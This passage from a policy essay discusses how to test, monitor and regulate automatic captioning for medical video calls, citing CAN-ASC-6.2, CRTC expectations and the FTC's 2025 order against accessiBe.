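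The tester could save time by concentrating on sentences where an error would be dangerous. For example, 300 speakers could each record a ten-second instruction containing "not" or "don't", for a total of 50 minutes. If the software kept every negative, the tester could be 95% confident that it would lose fewer than about 1% of them in similar recordings. That is still not very reassuring, because if a doctor gives two such instructions per appointment, a 1% failure rate would reverse an instruction in about one of every 50 appointments. But this test would expose a bad system quickly, and a better one could go on to the longer test.

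### Retesting after updates and monitoring live calls

A caption vendor can replace its model without telling a clinic that uses it. The new model may be more accurate on average but less accurate on the word "not" or for elderly patients. A contract could require notice of each update and a test before it takes effect.

Retesting can take much less work than the original test, because the company already has the recordings and correct transcripts. It can run the old and new models on the same 30,000 words of speech and check only where their captions differ. If there are 600 differences and each takes 20 seconds to judge, one person can finish in under three and a half hours. If the new model makes more serious errors, the company keeps the old one.

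Tests on recordings can still miss faults in the live service, such as a setting that cuts off the start of each sentence. Monitoring real medical appointments would catch these faults, but it would mean recording patients. The working group suggested placing test calls through the ordinary telephone network, and a video-call company could do the same on its own service. Two actors could stage an appointment every week while a tester compared the captions with what they said.

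The company could also ask for permission to check short samples of real calls. Everyone on a call would have to agree, and the calls of people who agree may be easier to caption than those of people who refuse, so these samples should supplement the staged calls. Requests for a human captioner would be another warning sign. SiriusXM and Pandora agreed to evaluate their transcripts every year, but a caption company that updates its model every month needs to check more often.

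### Error reports and human fallback

The CRTC thinks a button for reporting errors could help streaming services find and fix bad captions much faster, without making viewers file a formal complaint. It also expects services to document reported errors and, if possible, to keep a copy of a withdrawn programme for 30 days while a complaint about it is in progress.

Everyone on a video call should have a button for reporting caption errors. In a medical appointment, for example, the doctor is more likely than a deaf patient to notice that a caption has reversed an instruction. If both people agree, the report could include the last few seconds of sound so the company can hear what went wrong. CAN-ASC-6.2 requires organisations to acknowledge such reports, give a timeline for dealing with them and let people report anonymously.

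The button also needs to help during the call. The doctor could correct the caption or type the instruction in the chat, and the patient could ask for a human captioner. CAN-ASC-6.2 requires alternatives with "equivalent availability, reasonable timeliness, cost and convenience". A human captioner who can't join until next Thursday doesn't meet that requirement if the patient needs her prescription today.

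One clause of CAN-ASC-6.2 could harm people who depend on captions, because it requires an organisation to stop using a system that degrades until it no longer meets accessibility criteria, and to wait until the problem is fixed. This works for software that wrongly rejects disabled job applicants, because a manager can read the applications instead, but switching off bad captions may leave a deaf patient with no captions at all. The organisation should have a replacement ready before it stops using the failing captions, such as the previous model or a human captioner. If it has no replacement, it should warn callers and let them decide whether to continue.

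### Publishing results and the accessiBe order

The working group recommended that the tester publish each company's average scores with their margins of error. The margins would be wide for serious errors. If a tester finds two serious errors in 30,000 words, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per 30,000 words. Publishing the range would stop a company with two errors from advertising itself as twice as safe as a competitor with four.

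Published results would also make it easier to challenge false advertising. For example, the company accessiBe claimed that its AI plug-in, accessWidget, could make any website comply with WCAG. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, alleged that this was false because the plug-in failed to make basic parts of websites accessible, including menus, headings, tables and images. It also accused the company of presenting reviews as independent when they were not.

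AccessiBe agreed to pay $1 million, and the FTC made its order final in April 2025. The order bars the company from claiming without evidence that its automated products can make any website comply with WCAG, or keep it compliant as its content changes. The order binds only accessiBe, but the FTC could bring a similar case against a caption company. A company that advertised "99% accuracy for medical appointments" but had tested its software only on audiobooks would have trouble showing that its claim was true.

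The FTC's order didn't require accessiBe to make any website accessible, and the same approach wouldn't require companies to improve captions. A company that sells bad captions but makes no promises about them hasn't deceived anyone. The FTC can make advertising more honest, which helps clinics choose between products, but a minimum standard of quality has to come from accessibility law.

### Cost, box-ticking and withdrawal

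Testing each group of speakers separately in each setting increases the work. Suppose the company tests three settings with five groups of speakers and checks 30,000 words for each of the 15 combinations, which is 50 hours of speech in total. If making the correct transcripts takes as long as correcting television captions, it would take about 185 hours of skilled work, or roughly five weeks for one person. Recruiting speakers, judging the errors and paying deaf testers would be additional costs.

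A large video-call company could easily afford this testing, and a single test would benefit thousands of clinics, but a start-up with three employees might not be able to afford it. Companies could share one set of recordings and pay an independent tester to run them, which is cheaper than each making its own. A regulator could also exempt the smallest companies, as the European Accessibility Act does for those providing services, or require only the 50-minute test from them. Patients whose clinics use these companies would have less protection, so a clinic should still check the captions before relying on them for someone who can't hear.

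The box-ticking objection is harder to answer because CAN-ASC-6.2 mostly prescribes processes, such as consulting disabled people, training staff and keeping a registry. A company could do all of this conscientiously and still sell captions that reverse the meaning of medical instructions. Consultation also takes up disabled people's time. Streaming services warned the CRTC of "consultation fatigue" when it considered asking them to consult caption users regularly. They had an interest in fewer obligations, but the concern is reasonable. The CRTC still expects a yearly consultation about captions, but lets services combine it with consultations they already hold under the Accessible Canada Act.

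Limits on serious errors would make paperwork less useful for compliance, because testers would count how often the software makes mistakes such as dropping a "not" in recordings the company has not seen. Companies might still neglect whatever the test doesn't measure. If it covers negatives and drug names, for example, they might pay less attention to speaker labels. The tester would therefore have to change the recordings regularly and compare the scores with how well deaf people understood the captions.

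Companies might also withdraw captions to avoid the duty. Streaming services told the CRTC that having to caption their whole catalogues could lead them to offer less in Canada, which is partly why the CRTC gave them five years to do it. A phase-in would also help caption companies, which could start by publishing results and face penalties only later.

The risk that providers will withdraw captions depends mostly on what triggers the duty. If a rule applies only to companies that choose to offer captions, a company can avoid it by removing them, but removing them would break a rule that applies to everyone who offers video calls, as the FCC's caption requirements will from January 2027. The risk is greatest for free tools that no law requires, such as a volunteer's captioning app. A duty to publish known faults would suit such an app better than a limit on errors.

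A company might try to avoid testing its captions for medical use by writing "not for medical use" in its terms of service. In its draft guidelines on high-risk AI, the European Commission says that excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote that use. A regulator could treat captions the same way and require a company that advertises video calls to hospitals to test its captions for medical appointments, even if its terms exclude medical use.
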